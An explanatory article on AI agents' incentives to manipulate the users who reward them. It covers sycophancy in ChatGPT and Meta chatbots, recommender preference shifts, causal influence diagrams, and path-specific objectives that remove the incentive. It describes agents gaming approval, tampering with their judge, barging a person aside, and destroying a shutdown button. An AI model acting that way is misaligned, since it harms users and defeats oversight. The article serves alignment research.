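# Causal designs that remove an AI agent's incentive to change its user's preferences

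## How an agent can gain reward by changing its judge

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by scoring what it does. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a reward is a number that scores the action or its result. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the method's primary goal.

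In a board game, the reward is easy to specify, such as a point for a win. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful email, so people rate answers or pick the better of two, and developers use these judgments as the reward. Developers also commonly train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely.

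Approval is a stand-in for having served the person well, but in practice an agent can gain approval while serving people worse. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Meta chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users can leave on its messages. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts collected 28% more of them in a live test, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often leave a heart to close a conversation, and models trained too heavily on hearts began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal and thinks this probably contributed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*,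 found that conversations with the Claude assistant that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had above-average thumbs-up rates.

A sugary goodbye exploits users' existing tastes. An agent could also change those tastes so that work of the same or worse quality earns more approval than before.

### An assistant trained on satisfaction

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) opens with a personal assistant whose designers want it to be useful to its user. The natural method is to ask the user regularly how satisfied she is and train the assistant to maximise her ratings. Her ratings would rise if the assistant did better work, but also if she became easier to satisfy, either because she had come to give high ratings in general or because her wants had become simple enough for a few rules to capture.

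An assistant can get a higher total rating by changing the user than by working conscientiously. Suppose she rates each week out of ten. A conscientious assistant gets a 7 every week, or 364 over a year. Another spends the first four weeks coaxing her to expect less, which irritates her, so it gets 5s. After that she no longer minds late replies and missed details, and she gives it 9s for the remaining forty-eight weeks, for a total of 452. Training on total satisfaction favours the second policy, and the total doesn't show that the 9s came from what is in effect a different judge.

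Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the structure down. Let θₜ stand for everything about the person that affects her evaluations at time t, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If she scores each step as it happens, the agent maximises the expected value of a sum which, slightly simplified, is

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

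where s is the state of the world and a the action. It is tempting to think of R as a fixed yardstick. But the agent's actions help to determine the later values of θ as well as the later values of s, so a policy that maximises the sum will make use of both. Yudkowsky, in *User maximization*, had put the point in words in 2016: if the user's instructions are a variable inside the formula that the AI maximises, and not a constant outside it, then its designer has told it to get easier instructions. His companion entry *User manipulation* makes the claim general. Any goal that an AI can reach only by way of its users gives it, by default, a reason to work on the users.

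An agent can learn to change its user without malice or even a plan. Uesato and colleagues use the word "incentive" informally for the kinds of behaviour that a learning algorithm tends to produce. If an assistant happens on a soothing phrase and its ratings then drift upward, it will use the phrase more, just as it would with a clearer layout. Whether it changes its user also depends on its capability, so a weak system can have the incentive without any visible result. Uesato and colleagues argue for dealing with the incentive anyway, because the same training may produce the behaviour once systems are more capable.

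Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a feed shows, have the same incentive. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain why some preferences yield more reward than others: a platform may have more content for them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. In their simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove a whole group of simulated users to the same preferences. They note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. They also note that a system that completely overwrote its users' preferences would score well on the usual engagement metrics, provided the users stayed engaged.

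### Why a better reward function does not settle the matter

The reward function could penalise changes to the user that would otherwise earn reward, but someone would have to specify which changes to penalise. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls writing down which user preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". Besides the difficulty, the paper also objects that for something like political views there may be no well-defined ethical ranking, or it may be unethical to codify one. Even where a ranking exists, the agent's designers may not be the right people to trust with describing it.

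The problem can arise even with a single user. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. So it soothes them and goes along with the fast food, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. She endorses this outcome, though she might have found it horrifying when she made the request. Anyone designing a penalty on bad changes has to choose which of her two judgements to use.

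Their formal term for such a case is normative ambiguity, which means that no single policy is optimal under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. They also observe that the same influence can look welcome when the same mathematics is used to describe a different story. If that is right, a designer cannot determine the correct penalty from the model alone, however accurate the model is.

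A narrower rule would forbid only manipulation, but it would have to distinguish manipulating a person from advising one. The forum essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts in the alignment literature to draw this distinction and finds none that could be used to build it into an AI's motivation. Even plainly stated, true information can change what a person wants. A ban on all influence would rule out tutoring software and therapy chatbots, which people use in order to change.

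Giving the judge better help does not remove the incentive either. In a family of proposals called scalable oversight, a helper AI advises the person who gives the feedback, for example by pointing out an error in a credible-looking summary or warning her of an attempt at manipulation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, grant that this may make manipulation harder. But the agent's behaviour still affects the person's judgement, which still determines the reward. The agent also gains an incentive to deceive the helper.

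### Three aims that sound alike

"An agent that leaves its user's preferences alone" could describe an agent that does not influence them, one that keeps them as they are, or one that has no incentive to change them. These three designs behave differently. Suppose the user of the personal assistant wants something to read on the train. A certain gardening book would suit her very well, and it might also turn her into a gardener.

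An agent that must not influence a user's preferences cannot suggest the book, unless she was going to take up gardening anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with one that does nothing, and count any difference in the probabilities of the paths her preferences might take as influence. Very little useful behaviour passes this test. When they imposed it as a constraint on their own small examples, doing nothing was the only optimal policy left in most of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) relaxes the requirement by capping both how far in total and how fast a person's preferences may diverge from the course they would have taken under a reference policy. These caps limit the agent's influence, but it may still have a reason to use as much influence as they allow.

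An agent that keeps her preferences as they are has a reason to hide the book. If a friend lends her a copy, it has a reason to talk her out of the hobby. People change on their own, so keeping them unchanged can take a lot of influence. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues, who try the user's initial preferences as a standard of safety in their recommender study, call the idea very crude. A gentler version penalises the agent if the user develops differently from how she would have without it, but Ward and colleagues find that the agent may still try to stop her from developing new interests, because these could move her away from that baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry about fixed targets to ordinary personalisation, objecting that assistants which aim at a user's currently inferred preferences fail to account for later changes in the user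 or in society.

An agent with no incentive to change her preferences recommends the book if it is a good read for the train. Its objective neither rewards nor penalizes it if she becomes a gardener, so it has no reason to steer her towards the hobby or away from it. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a content-selecting algorithm has a reason to control its users' opinions only if the content affects the opinions and the opinions affect the algorithm's objective. Designers can do little about the effect of content on opinions, but they can rewrite the objective so that a changed opinion earns no reward.

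The distinction resembles the ordinary one between what people intend and what they bring about without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines it precisely for artificial agents. An outcome is intended if it is useful for reaching the agent's goal, and an accidental side effect if it only comes along with the action. An agent with no incentive to change its user's preferences may still cause her to become a gardener, but only as a side effect.

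Path-specific objectives, evaluation by current or counterfactual preferences, decoupled approval and one-step reward are all meant to remove the incentive. They alter, respectively, which effects of an action count, which preferences are used for scoring, which action the feedback concerns, and how far ahead reward is counted. None of them guarantees that the user will stay the same or that any changes will be good for her. Farquhar and colleagues say that the approach is safe only where unintended changes are unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability.

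One objection to such an agent is that it might be a poor teacher, because it is indifferent to what its user ends up thinking. The essay on empowerment and corrigibility argues that an AI cannot explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether its listener ends up understanding it, and that what people believe is entangled with what they want. The objection matters little for software that books trains, but a great deal for an adviser on questions where the user does not yet know what she thinks.

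### The assistant that must present a choice somehow

Stuart Armstrong's post *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) describes a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the photographs on top will influence how he remembers his grandnephews. Putting the best pictures of one grandnephew there would clearly be manipulation, and a representative selection seems much better. But the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery, and it is unclear which of these the selection should represent. The problem gets worse if the billionaire asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, because the valet's choice of what to mention first then helps form the values the billionaire will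 use to decide.

Paul Christiano, whose ideas the post criticises, replied that one can judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve rather than by its surface behaviour or where the person ends up. His reply resembles the idea behind the designs that remove incentives. Armstrong answered that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful statements, and that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was trying to let his employer write his will to the best of his abilities.

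An assistant that predicts people well, put in the valet's place, has to list one option first and has to describe a treatment either by how many patients survive or by how many die. Each way of presenting the same options and facts is a framing, and a change of framing can change what a person chooses. Declining to present anything also has a foreseeable result. If the assistant can predict the decision that would follow from each framing, then it picks a decision when it picks a framing, whether or not its objective rewards the decision. A designer who has removed the incentive can say that the assistant did not select the framing for the answer it would produce. But something still determined the framing, and since every available framing would have settled the decision, the user may reasonably ask what removing the incentive guarantees her.

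## Causal influence diagrams and incentives to control

A designer who claims to have removed an agent's incentive to change its user needs a definition of "incentive" that other people can check. Most of this work uses a definition that grew out of research published from 2019 onwards by Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind. They draw the agent's decision problem as a graph of causes and effects, then look for a path from the agent's decision, through the user, to the agent's reward. The graph is easy to use, but the underlying definition takes longer to set out because it compares what the agent brings about with a combination of events that would never occur.

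### Structural causal models

Causal influence diagrams build on Judea Pearl's structural causal model. All the randomness in such a model comes from background variables, one for each variable of interest and each independent of the others. Every variable of interest is a fixed function of its background variable and its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing into it. The arrows never form a loop, so the values of the background variables determine everything else in the model.

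Take a feed that puts one of two posts, A or B, at the top of a user's screen. Let D be the post, O her opinions once she has seen the headline, and U her response, which is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. The post affects her opinions, and the post and her opinions both affect whether she clicks. Post A leaves her opinions alone, while post B shifts them. Suppose these are the probabilities of a click:

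| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Of these combinations, only post A with unchanged opinions and post B with shifted opinions ever occur. The model still needs numbers for the other two because a function must have a value for every input. The background variable for clicks can be a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 100. With post B and shifted opinions, the user clicks if the draw is 80 or less, and the other cells work the same way.

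An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Under do(O = unchanged), for instance, the user's opinions stay the same whichever post she sees. A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention on another variable. For example, O(A), the potential response of her opinions to do(D = A), is the opinions she would have after seeing post A.

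The definition of an incentive needs a nested potential response, in which the intervention sets a variable to one of these hypothetical values. If the feed shows post B, we compute U(O(A)) by keeping post B on the screen, giving the user the opinions she would have had after post A, which are her unchanged ones, and working out whether she clicks. The background variables stay the same throughout, so the comparison concerns the same user on the same day. A draw of 60 is below 80, so she ordinarily clicks on post B, but it is above 45, so she doesn't click with her opinions held at O(A). If the draw is 30, she clicks either way. Over all the draws, holding her opinions at O(A) lowers the probability of a click from 0.80 to 0.45.

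*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same construction with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The nested response is how well the students would do in the test if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance were the same as if it had been put online.

### Decisions, utilities and the definition

A causal influence diagram is the same kind of graph with two special types of node. A decision node represents a choice the agent makes, and a utility node represents something it is trying to maximise. The rest are chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe before it chooses.

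The diagram shows only which variables affect which others. A structural causal influence model adds the functions and probabilities for every node except the decision, and the agent supplies the decision's function, called its policy. Once the policy is fixed, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested responses are defined as before.

In the feed, the click is the only utility, and the agent observes nothing before it chooses. Post A gets 0.50 clicks on average and post B gets 0.80. Any policy that mixes the two averages between 0.50 and 0.80 clicks, so the only optimal policy is to always show post B.

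By Carey and colleagues' definition, the agent has a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is a context c (a set of observations the agent could actually make) and an alternative decision d such that

E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

where both expectations assume the optimal policy. The right-hand side is the utility the agent can expect. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under the other decision, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects.

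For the feed, let X be the user's opinions and let d be post A. The right-hand side is 0.80 and the left-hand side is 0.45, so the agent has a control incentive on her opinions. The difference is how much the agent gains from changing them. If her opinions had not changed, post B would have done worse than post A.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility. In the feed, the first copy determines whether the user's opinions shift, and the second determines which post she sees. With post B on the screen, the first copy can raise the agent's utility by 0.35 clicks.

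An agent can have a control incentive without changing the user's opinions. If post B's chances with shifted opinions were only 0.48, the agent's best choice would be post A. It would still have a control incentive under the definition, because shifting the user's opinions as post B would have would lower post A's chances from 0.50 to 0.40. This agent has a reason to keep her opinions as they are, like the assistant that talks its user out of gardening.

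Because the definition requires an incentive to be present "for every optimal policy", it can miss cases where an optimal agent changes the user's opinions. Suppose post A earned 0.80 whatever the user's opinions were. Both posts would then be optimal, and an agent that showed post A would neither gain nor lose through her opinions. By the definition there would be no incentive, but an optimal agent might still show post B and shift her opinions.

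### Testing the graph

Designers rarely know numbers like those in the table, but they can often rule out an incentive without them. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the decision through X to a utility node.

In the lecturer's diagram, attendance lies on a path from the lecturer's decision to the test results the lecturer cares about, because putting the lecture online affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision does not affect illness, so there can be no incentive to control it.

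One half of the proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's decision does not affect X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

For the other half, Carey and colleagues take any graph that has a path through X and build a model in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility at the end of the path equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Setting X as if the agent had chosen 0 sends a 0 down the rest of the path, so utility drops from 1 to 0.

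A graph "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers would produce it, but the agent may not have that incentive under the actual numbers. Suppose the user clicked on post B with probability 0.80 whether or not her opinions shifted. Holding her opinions fixed would then not reduce the agent's expected clicks, so the agent would have no incentive to control them, although it would still shift them every time it showed post B.

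The more useful half of the theorem for safety is that without a path, no choice of parameters can create the incentive. Path-specific objectives use this result by removing the path. The test doesn't cover influence that gains the agent nothing, so *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a separate "impact incentive" for it.

### From value of control to control incentives

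*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined the first version of the idea, which was broader. An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could obtain more utility by choosing both its own policy and how that variable behaves. Decision analysts call the gain the value of control. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. The system would do better if the person exercised more or if somebody upgraded the tracker's firmware, so it has an intervention incentive on both the exercise and the firmware, even if its recommendations affect neither.

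The 2019 paper acknowledges that if the model is literally true, an agent cannot change a variable beyond its reach, just as people cannot weaken gravity even if they wish to. But models only approximate reality, and an agent may find a route its designers left out. Players have found sequences of moves that make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, and an agent could in principle use such a trick to rewrite its own reward. On this view, an intervention incentive indicates something that may need protection.

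Carey and colleagues objected that the concept of an intervention incentive overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. Take a chess program that cannot make its opponent resign. It would win at once if the opponent did, so by the 2019 definition it has an intervention incentive on the resignation. Their control incentive also requires that the agent's decision be able to affect the variable.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the concept's current name, instrumental control incentive. It treats value of control as a separate concept with its own graphical test. Carey later extended the definition of control incentives from single variables to sets of variables.

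The difference between what an agent would like to influence and what it can influence helps to explain the counterfactual oracle, a design by Stuart Armstrong that the 2019 paper analyses. An AI rewarded for predicting share prices correctly has a reason to make self-fulfilling prophecies. If investors trust it, its forecast that a company will fail may make the company fail. Armstrong's design tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is zero whatever happens, which breaks the path from the world to the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer and a machine later scores it against the true outcome, so the path from the answer to the world is broken.

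Researchers still use the diagrams for new problems. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Responding to people and acting on purpose

The framework also covers influence in the opposite direction, from the world to the agent. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to it would change the agent's decision. Carey describes a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects later grades, while gender affects neither. An optimal predictor therefore responds to race through the school and can ignore gender. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race.

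In that example a response incentive is a reason for concern, but in an assistant it is often what designers want. An assistant should respond to an instruction to shut down, and to what its user prefers, without steering either. No single node can have both incentives, because a response incentive requires a path from the node to the decision, a control incentive requires a path from the decision to the node, and the graph has no loops. A diagram of an assistant therefore has to include the user's preferences at least twice, once before the decision and once after it, to show both incentives.

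Control incentives are also closely related to intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that an agent intends to influence a variable if it would have had no reason to prefer its action were the effect going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on their idea. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to receive it anyway. But he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

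The paper also corrects Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intending a particular outcome, which picks out the best possible outcome even if the agent cannot affect it. For example, a video recommender might get its highest reward when its user falls asleep with the app running. By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends her to "watch" only on the nights when she falls asleep. Under the paper's definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision can affect.

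*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive. For particular numbers, though, one can be present without the other, as in the feed example. If the user's opinions were going to shift anyway, post A would earn 0.40 and post B would earn 0.80. The agent would still choose post B, so by the paper's definition it doesn't intend to shift her opinions. Carey adds a second test, for what the thesis calls subtractive intent, which checks whether the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative if it lost only its influence on the variable. Without the shift, post B earns 0.45, which is less than post A's 0.50, so by this test the agent does intend the shift. Someone checking whether a recommender was deliberately changing people's opinions could therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable definitions.

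Intentions depend on what an agent believes, which is hard to examine in a real system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore adds a test that uses only behaviour. An agent counts as intending an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin, it told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get an ambulance sent.

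The test can also give a strange result. GPT-4 translated a set of instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. The added claim more likely alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

### What the analysis assumes

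*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph and derives the agent's incentives. Someone has to draw the graph, and a missing arrow can hide an incentive. If the feed's designers believed headlines never change opinions, they would leave out the arrow from D to O and find no control incentive on opinions. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws the diagram of its own task and revises it as it interacts with its environment, but then the analysis depends on the agent's understanding of the task.

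Even a causal graph with no missing arrows can be falsely reassuring. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a redesigned feed has no incentive to change its user's opinions but still has an incentive to make her anxious. If the posts that make her anxious are the same ones that shift her opinions, the feed will show her much the same posts as before.

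The definition also assumes an optimal agent. This makes it independent of how the agent works inside, but a real system may be too weak to exploit a path that exists, or may have learned habits that do not maximise its objective. The graphical test gives only a yes or a no, so a shift in opinions worth 0.35 clicks looks the same on the graph as one worth a thousandth of a click. Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

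Finally, the basic theorem covers one decision by one agent, but an assistant makes many decisions over a year. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the theorem to many decisions. An analyst can assume that every other decision follows a fixed policy, although real policies adapt to one another. An analyst can also treat the agent's whole policy as one large decision, but this works only with a single agent and doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to.

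The single-decision test can miss incentives in systems with several learning components. In actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to maximize that prediction. No path runs from the actor's choice through the state of the world to the prediction, so the test finds no incentive to control the world. But the critic is trained to predict the actual reward, so an actor maximizing its prediction behaves as if it were trying to control the world for reward.

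## Path-specific objectives

A designer usually cannot stop headlines from changing what people think, but can remove the path through a user's opinions from the causal model used to score the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called it a "path-specific objective". The designer works out what the user's opinions would have been under some default action, then scores every action as if she held those opinions. The agent may still change her opinions, but it earns no reward for doing so.

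### Delicate and robust state

The method first divides the state of the world into two parts. The delicate state, z, holds whatever the agent must not use as a means, such as a person's preferences. The robust state, s, is everything else. For example, the designers of a recommender may know exactly how much they value bandwidth, so they can put it in s and let the agent trade it off freely.

Something counts as delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. "Subtle" means that it is hard to write a reward for, and Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why this might be so. Two are already familiar: its values may have no defensible ranking, or nobody may trust the designers to write one down. The other three are:

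- The reward may be unenforceable. If z is the program that computes the agent's reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The reward may be illegal. Rewarding a trading agent for moving a share price is easy, but it may amount to market manipulation.
- Designers may want a division of labour, much as we ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

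A state is "manipulable" if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Leaving a delicate state out of the reward formula is not enough to remove the agent's incentive to change it. The feed's reward counted only clicks, yet the feed still had an incentive to change its user's preferences.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which means that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but would stay shut if someone fumbled with it for an hour or used it as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction in computer security between protecting against accidents and protecting against attacks. Making people type a folder's name before they delete it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a password helps with both.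 Path-specific objectives suit states that are already fairly safe from accidents but not from attack.

Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that a person's political beliefs may be stable enough that ordinary behaviour does not harm them, since most people already live with pressure from many directions and can still think for themselves. One example of ordinary behaviour that does harm shows that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, and stability will usually be a matter of degree.

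### Effects along chosen paths

The mathematics behind path-specific objectives comes from statistics. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective.

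Pearl calls the change in recovery when each patient takes the drug, along with the amount of aspirin he would have taken without the drug, the natural direct effect. A trial that banned aspirin would not measure this effect, because people also take aspirin for headaches that the drug didn't cause. If the experimenter instead prescribes the same dose of aspirin for everybody, the resulting change is the controlled direct effect.

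The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same patient. Suppose he takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. Without the drug he would take no aspirin, so the drug's natural direct effect on him is zero. But if the experimenter prescribes aspirin, the drug cures him, so its controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

Pearl extends the natural direct effect to any set of paths. The analyst chooses the arrows along which an effect may travel. Each variable keeps its function, but any input that arrives along one of the other arrows takes the value it would have had under a reference action. The path-specific effect of an action is the difference between its outcome in this altered model and the outcome under the reference action. Pearl describes the operation as switching off a path, which is different from fixing a variable.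 A designer who wants a feed to leave its user's opinions alone needs the same operation. Her opinions may still vary for many reasons, but in the altered model the feed's choice cannot affect clicks by changing them.

### The objective

In the feed with two posts, let the baseline be post A, which leaves the user's opinions unchanged. The path-specific objective scores a post d by

E[U(d, O(A))]

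which is the probability of a click when post d is on the screen and the user has the opinions she would have had after post A. Post A now scores 0.50 and post B scores 0.45, so the agent shows post A. Under the ordinary objective, post B won by 0.80 to 0.50.

Post B leads by 0.30 clicks only because it is popular with people whose opinions it has already shifted. Switching from post A to post B without changing her opinions reduces clicks by 0.05, and shifting her opinions while post A stays on the screen reduces them by 0.10. If these effects simply added up, as they do in a linear model, combining the two changes would produce no extra clicks. The path-specific objective excludes those extra clicks because they depend on the route through her opinions.

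The agent would still show post B if it earned 0.60 clicks from a user with unchanged opinions, and her opinions would shift as a side effect.

In general, the objective scores an action a by

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where ā is the baseline action, Z(ā) is the course that the delicate state would take after ā, and U is the total future reward. Pearl's definition also subtracts the reward under ā, but that amount is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one is best.

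An assistant acts many times, so Farquhar and colleagues fill in its later actions with the policy it currently expects to follow, which leaves one decision to analyse. They then delete every arrow from an action, or from the robust state, to a later delicate state. Deleting only the arrows from actions would leave an indirect path through the robust state. For example, an assistant could sign its user up for a gardening club, which changes her calendar, and the club could then change her preferences. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still has to take her preferences into account, at their baseline values.

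The trimmed graph has no path from the action to any later delicate state, so by the theorem on control incentives, an agent in that graph has no incentive to control such a state, whatever the graph's parameters. By Pearl's definition, maximising the path-specific objective in the real environment is the same as maximising ordinary reward in the trimmed graph. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective therefore has the incentives of the trimmed graph, although it still acts in the real environment, where the deleted arrows exist.

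### Choosing the baseline

The proof works for any baseline, but the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the designers' choice. If post B is the feed's default, the user's opinions count as shifted whichever post the agent shows. Post A then scores 0.40 and post B scores 0.80, so the agent shows post B, just as it did under the ordinary objective. It still has no incentive to control her opinions, because nothing it does affects the opinions used to calculate its score.

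Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline, which differ in how much the designers have to know:

- A policy baseline uses a default policy that the designers trust and predicts how the delicate state would develop under it. They need a simulation of the whole system that is good enough to show what would have happened. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice.
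- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself. The designers need to know its usual course but do not have to simulate another policy.
- A fixed baseline holds the delicate state at a recorded value, such as its value when the agent acts. The designers only have to measure it, but they should expect it to change little over the period that they score.

For an assistant that picks a year of books for a ten-year-old, a fixed baseline would score next summer's books by the child's tastes today. A state baseline would use the way tastes usually develop between ten and eleven, and a policy baseline might use the way this child's tastes would develop if a good school librarian picked the books. The appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, as *Constructive Alignment* points out for its own reference policy, so better measurement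 alone won't settle which baseline to use.

The baseline value also must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path the objective is meant to remove. If the designers use the delicate state's actual trajectory as the baseline, for example, they get the ordinary objective again. The baseline should not depend on the policy being trained either, because the standard proofs that training converges to an optimal policy would no longer apply.

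### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a fixed baseline with an agent that tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way always works, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, so the reward is only 1. The short way would give a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and nothing happens if the agent tries it. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which gives no reward but clears the path.

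An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The agent with the path-specific objective scores its options as if the person stayed on the path, so barging and then taking the short way is worth nothing. It therefore takes the long way, which is worth 1.

In this example, the designers could easily have penalised pushing. Farquhar and colleagues use such a penalty to check the result. Their "oracle" reward, which neither agent is trained on, deducts 11 for each push. Under this reward, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the agent with the path-specific objective gets 1, the best possible score. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a reward.

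The agent might also push the person into the river by accident. Farquhar and colleagues test an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally barges unintentionally. It then takes the short way, which scores 10 because the baseline is the person's position when the agent makes its decision, and the person is already in the river by then. This agent scores 1.43 on average and gets 0.9 from the oracle. The oracle would have given it less if it had avoided the open path after an accident, since the penalty for the push applied either way.

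This behaviour depends on updating the baseline at each decision. If the designers had recorded the person's position only at the start, the agent would keep treating the path as blocked and take the long way round even after the person had moved. With updating, if an assistant's user takes up gardening for any reason, including the assistant's own clumsy recommendation, its next choice will serve a gardener. That seems right for a hobby, but it also means that each unintended change becomes the baseline for the next decision, so nothing in the objective leads the assistant to restore the user's original preferences.

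### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Before the 2022 paper, Chris Olah had suggested the idea of ignoring one channel, and Jessica Taylor had formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Suppose an agent's action affects an outcome C, partly through some quantity B that the agent should not try to influence. In Taylor's version, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions. To evaluate it, we draw two actions independently. The first affects C directly, and the second determines B. A distribution d is optimal if no other distribution would do better at generating the first action while d generates the second, so the baseline is in effect the agent's own behaviour.

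A baseline that moves with the agent can lead to odd results. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI has four options. It can make ten paperclips, after which people press its shutdown button; shut down immediately, in which case nobody presses the button; press the button itself; or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. If the button is not pressed, the AI gets one point per paperclip. If the button is pressed, it gets ten points for having shut down immediately and none for having made paperclips.

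No single action is optimal. If the AI makes paperclips, the button gets pressed, so it should have shut down. If it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to choose between the two at random with equal probability, which gives each an expected score of 5. But the AI never actually gets any points, because the button always ends up in the state that rewards the other action. With a fixed baseline of "not pressed", the AI would make its ten paperclips and leave the button alone, because destroying it would mean making one fewer paperclip for no gain.

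A commenter on the post found another problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether people will press the button, and the agent sees the result before choosing what to make. It is rewarded for paperclips only if the button is pressed, and for staples only if it isn't. The agent should use the result, but Taylor's formula calculates the reward from a separate draw with its own coin toss. So the agent ignores the toss it saw and makes whichever product earns more reward on average. An assistant with this flaw would ignore clear signs that its user was about to take up gardening on her own. Farquhar and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because the real and baseline actions share background variables, so the coin lands the same way for both.

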